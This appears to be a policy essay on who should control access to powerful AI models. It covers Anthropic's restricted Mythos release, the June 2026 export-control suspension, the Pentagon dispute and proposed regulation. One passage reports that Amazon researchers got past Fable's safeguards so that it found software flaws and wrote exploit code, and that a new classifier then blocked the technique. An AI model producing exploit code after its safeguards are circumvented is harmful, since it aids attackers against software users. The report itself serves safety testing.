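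Some critics want other kinds of groups included. Scorah and Petras (2026), in *Anthropic Warned Big Companies About Mythos*, called Anthropic's decision to warn others laudable, but objected that it had turned to 12 technology and finance companies and about 40 other organisations without including a single labour union or group that works to hold AI companies to account. The founding partners did include the Linux Foundation, a non-profit, though its work is supporting software projects.

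Scorah and Petras acknowledge the argument that a cybersecurity problem needs a cybersecurity response, but people can help decide who gets access to a dangerous model without using it themselves. A nurses' union would not find flaws any faster, but it could reasonably have a say in whether hospitals get access before banks. Deciding which groups should have a say is harder. Scorah and Petras describe their own field as new, fragmented and underfunded, and nobody elected its organisations either. Including them would bring in neglected interests, but it would not by itself give the public control of the decision.

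The Stimson Center argues in *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) that the restrictions themselves are the larger mistake, because they concentrate control in a few companies and American agencies and draw money and attention away from making computer systems more resilient. It expects freely downloadable models to match Mythos within a year, so the restrictions would gain little time. It also notes that the Trump administration proposed cutting $700 million from the 2027 budget of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect American networks.

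The proposed cut is good evidence that the government was neglecting resilience, but not that access restrictions caused the neglect, since a government can fund both. Anthropic also restricted Mythos partly so that its partners could repair their software first. The concern about power does not depend on this trade-off, because a few firms would still be deciding whose systems to protect first even if every partner used the model well. The Stimson Center concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, so the remaining disagreement is about how long a company should be allowed to restrict access.

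### Why somebody has to decide

Anthropic's supporters can reply that no institution existed to decide who should get access, and the decision could not wait for one. Publishing Mythos for anyone to download would also have been a decision made for others, including patients whose hospitals criminals might have attacked with it, and nobody could have reversed that decision. Withholding the model from everyone would have denied it to cybersecurity defenders without consulting them.

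Every option involved Anthropic deciding for other people, so that alone cannot be the complaint. Critics have a stronger case on procedure, when they ask whether the company publishes its criteria and gives reasons for refusals, whether the people deciding have a financial interest in the result, and whether anyone outside can overrule them. Anthropic published detailed criteria for the three-tier programme it was running by October. These help applicants understand the rules, but the company still wrote them and applies them.

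Urgency is also only a temporary excuse. A neighbour who smells gas may clear a building without asking permission, but she does not get to run it afterwards. By October, six months had passed since Anthropic first chose its partners, and a standing programme needs a better defence than an emergency one. The excuse covers only Anthropic's choice of users, not its earlier decision to build the model.

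### The export controls of June 2026

The most obvious remedy is to let the government choose who gets access. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026), which gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under the framework, developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, and work with officials to select those partners. The section on frontier models states that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence for releasing AI models.

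Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, it received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. According to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), the company now needed an individual licence to export or transfer either model to any destination or to any "foreign person" wherever located, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

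The letter in effect required Anthropic to control access by nationality. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including the Americans whom the order did not restrict.

The two sides described the reasons differently. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued the same day, Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported from a copy of the letter that Lutnick had cited the risk of military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern deploying the models. These accounts can both be true, because the letter could name the feared users without explaining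 what they would gain from the models.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got past some of Fable's safeguards. They prompted the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models and found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried could write the exploit code, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. If Anthropic is right, the government had shut down a product used by hundreds of millions of people over a capability that attackers could already get elsewhere.

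Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that officials had evaluated the risks themselves. But when members asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to another part of the department (S&P Global, July 2026). Outsiders therefore had little more than his assurance to compare with Anthropic's tests.

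On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to organisations on a government list, which he reserved the right to change "at any time" (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). The list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable returned worldwide the next day. Mythos returned for a set of American organisations, while Anthropic went on negotiating with officials about its other partners, including those abroad.

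Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. It also flagged harmless coding requests more often, so some of the burden of the settlement fell on ordinary programmers. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to future models and to provide staff to help test them.

### Whether government control cured the defect

In April Anthropic drew up the list of who got access, and for a few days in late June the government did. An elected government has a better claim to decide than a company, but only if it acts within the law. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concludes that the order's legal basis appears "novel and uncertain". Export rules treat the release of technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. But somebody who sends Fable a question receives an answer and never sees the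 model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. The government could reply that foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities by collecting its answers. The essay responds that engineers can also reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the rules do not treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

The procedure was also minimal. Kessler confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order, and said that no such review was required. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that officials were making major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of open rules that apply equally to all. Kessler also told the committee that companies now knew his bureau had tools to limit the spread of their models if they did not follow the route in the executive order, which makes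 it hard to call that route voluntary.

Hyperdimensional, whose author describes himself as predisposed to sympathise with the administration, blamed both sides for the dispute. It compared the June order with how the Food and Drug Administration rejects medicines. The agency may refuse only for reasons set out in a statute, must explain them in writing, and faces appeals inside the agency and then in court. Lutnick's letter had few of these features. Anthropic asked for a similar power to block unsafe releases, under a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

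Politics may also have affected the decision. Anthropic and the administration were already in conflict, and the Stimson Center worried that officials could use safety controls to discipline companies they disliked. The evidence is mixed, however. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, which suggests a wider worry about cyber capabilities. But if the same official can restrict a company's product by letter and later change the customer list at will, the company cannot easily show that a grudge played no part.

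Simmons holds that a state may be legitimate with respect to some people and not others, depending on its relations with each of them, which raises a further difficulty for any national government. American voters can remove the officials who wrote the June letters. A foreign water company that was using Mythos to check its systems also lost access but has no such vote. It had no right to an American product, so it was not obviously wronged. But foreign governments may reasonably hesitate to depend on a defence that another state can withdraw overnight.

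### Anthropic's refusal to the Pentagon

Four months earlier, the government had challenged Anthropic's authority for the opposite reason, accusing it of restricting too much. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon did not allow using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person deciding (Fortune (2026)). The Pentagon wanted suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their tools, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic's CEO drew two red lines*. The Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company until 5:01 p.m. on 27 February to agree. ASIS International's *Anthropic Refuses Pentagon Demand to Remove AI Security and Safety Guardrails* reports that he threatened to stop using Claude and to invoke national-security powers against the company.

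Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused the day before the deadline. His company did not oppose military work in general. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote that it had been the first frontier AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks, and that the military already used Claude for intelligence analysis, among other work. The department then designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", and the two sides were still disputing the label in June.

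Amodei's reasons for the two limits differ. He said that mass domestic surveillance was "incompatible with democratic values" (DW (2026)). This is an objection to the intended use, because even a disciplined and properly authorised agency would be doing what he objects to. He opposed autonomous weapons on the grounds that AI systems are not yet reliable enough, but accepted in the statement that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense". Better engineering could answer that objection, but not the one to surveillance. But his limit on surveillance protects only people in the United States. If watching a whole population is wrong because of what it does to the people watched, their nationality should not matter much.

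Hegseth had a serious argument about authority. Voters choose the government, and Congress and the courts decide what the military may do. A company that sells lorries to the army does not approve each journey. If each supplier can add its own conditions, national defence depends on the consciences of a few unelected executives.

Anthropic can answer that it declined to supply a service and did not tell the army what to do. The Pentagon remained free to buy from someone else. On Simmons's view, a state cannot require unwilling people to take part merely because it is good and useful. Most governments claim wider powers than that, and many people think a government may compel a company to help in a real emergency. But the government would then need to show that it has the legal power to do so and that its need is great enough, and "any lawful use" is too broad to establish either.

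The same freedom to choose customers protects Anthropic in both disputes, which creates a problem for its critics and its supporters. Someone who thinks a private company had no right to pick the users of Mythos may find it awkward to applaud when the company refuses the military. But one decision is about the company's own conduct, while the other determines what happens to other people. A chemist who will not supply drugs for executions is deciding what she will take part in, and needs no authority over anyone else. If she had the only stock of a medicine and chose which towns received it, she would be deciding other people's fate, and the towns could fairly demand a say. Refusing to help with surveillance is like withholding the execution drugs, and choosing whom to protect from hackers first is like choosing which towns get the medicine.

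### Licences and regulator-run tiers

By early December 2026, members of Congress had made three proposals to write government control of frontier AI into law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for testing, and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to a licence, because developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would station government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models do unintended things to third parties. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. None of these proposals is law, so the executive order and the export rules remain the government's main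 tools.

These proposals concern whether a company may release a model more than who may use it afterwards. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* deals directly with users and compares three ways to assign AI systems to access tiers. Developers can assign the tiers themselves, which is fast but lacks an independent check. Legislators can set thresholds, which have authority but are slow to change. An independent body can certify each system against published criteria. The paper favors this last option, with national AI safety institutes certifying the systems and an international standards body coordinating the institutes. It acknowledges that restricting the strongest systems concentrates capability in fewer hands.

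| Arrangement | Who decides | What limits the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos release, April 2026 | The developer | Its own policy and public criticism |
| Export letters, June 2026 | The Commerce Secretary | Export law, whose reach is in dispute |
| Executive Order 14409 | Developer and officials together | The developer's consent, with export controls in reserve |
| MONITOR Act (proposed) | A regulator | A statute, if Congress passes it |
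| Regulator-run tiers (proposed) | An independent evaluation body | Published criteria and evidence |

An independent body with published criteria would answer most of Verma's complaint, because the manufacturer would no longer be the judge. But a body that gives reasons and hears appeals might need weeks to act, whereas Lutnick's order took effect within hours. Other fields usually compromise with a short emergency power that lapses unless the agency justifies it. If Congress had passed such a rule, officials could still have stopped Fable on 12 June, but they would have had to publish their evidence or let the model return.

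### A lawful decision about a wrongful use

MAIAM combines access tiers with a ceiling above which nobody should build a system, because access rules alone would allow "controlled access to systems that nobody should be operating". But the ceiling limits capability and autonomy, not purpose, so it would not rule out a small undressing model. The limits that AI companies are discussing would not rule it out either. To exclude such a model from every tier, a regulator would have to make a judgement about its use that the paper's formula does not include. The three proposals in Congress also concentrate on dangerous models.

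A public body can judge whether a use is acceptable, as the European Union did when it banned undressing tools. Lawmakers can also have the authority to permit a use and still be wrong to permit it. In 1927 the US Supreme Court upheld a Virginia law that let the state sterilise people whom officials considered unfit to have children. The judges and the superintendent who ordered the operation acted within their authority, and the surgeon was qualified to perform it. If a company had sold the state a machine for choosing the patients, the state could have improved the procedure by licensing the machine, limiting it to approved hospitals and allowing appeals, but it would still have wronged the people it sterilised.

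Simmons thinks that consent cannot bind people to immoral arrangements, so even a unanimous vote could not make an immoral programme legitimate. Philosophers who base legitimacy on fair procedures would say instead that a legitimate government can make an unjust decision that citizens may sometimes have to obey. On either account, a developer who cites a government's approval addresses who has the authority to decide, but not whether the capability's purpose is objectionable. Similarly, an Italian parliamentary committee found some of the country's use of spyware lawful, but this did not persuade activists who objected to spying on critics that it was right.

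Developers' consciences are not a reliable substitute for law. Executives have commercial interests, disagree with each other and can be replaced by their boards, and a company that is free to refuse a wrongful use is also free to refuse a good one. But a mistaken refusal does less damage than forced compliance with a wrongful request, at least while other suppliers exist, because a government with a good case can usually find another seller. When a single company controls a capability that hospitals or armies cannot do without, its refusal starts to determine public policy, and the public has a stronger claim to a say in the decision.
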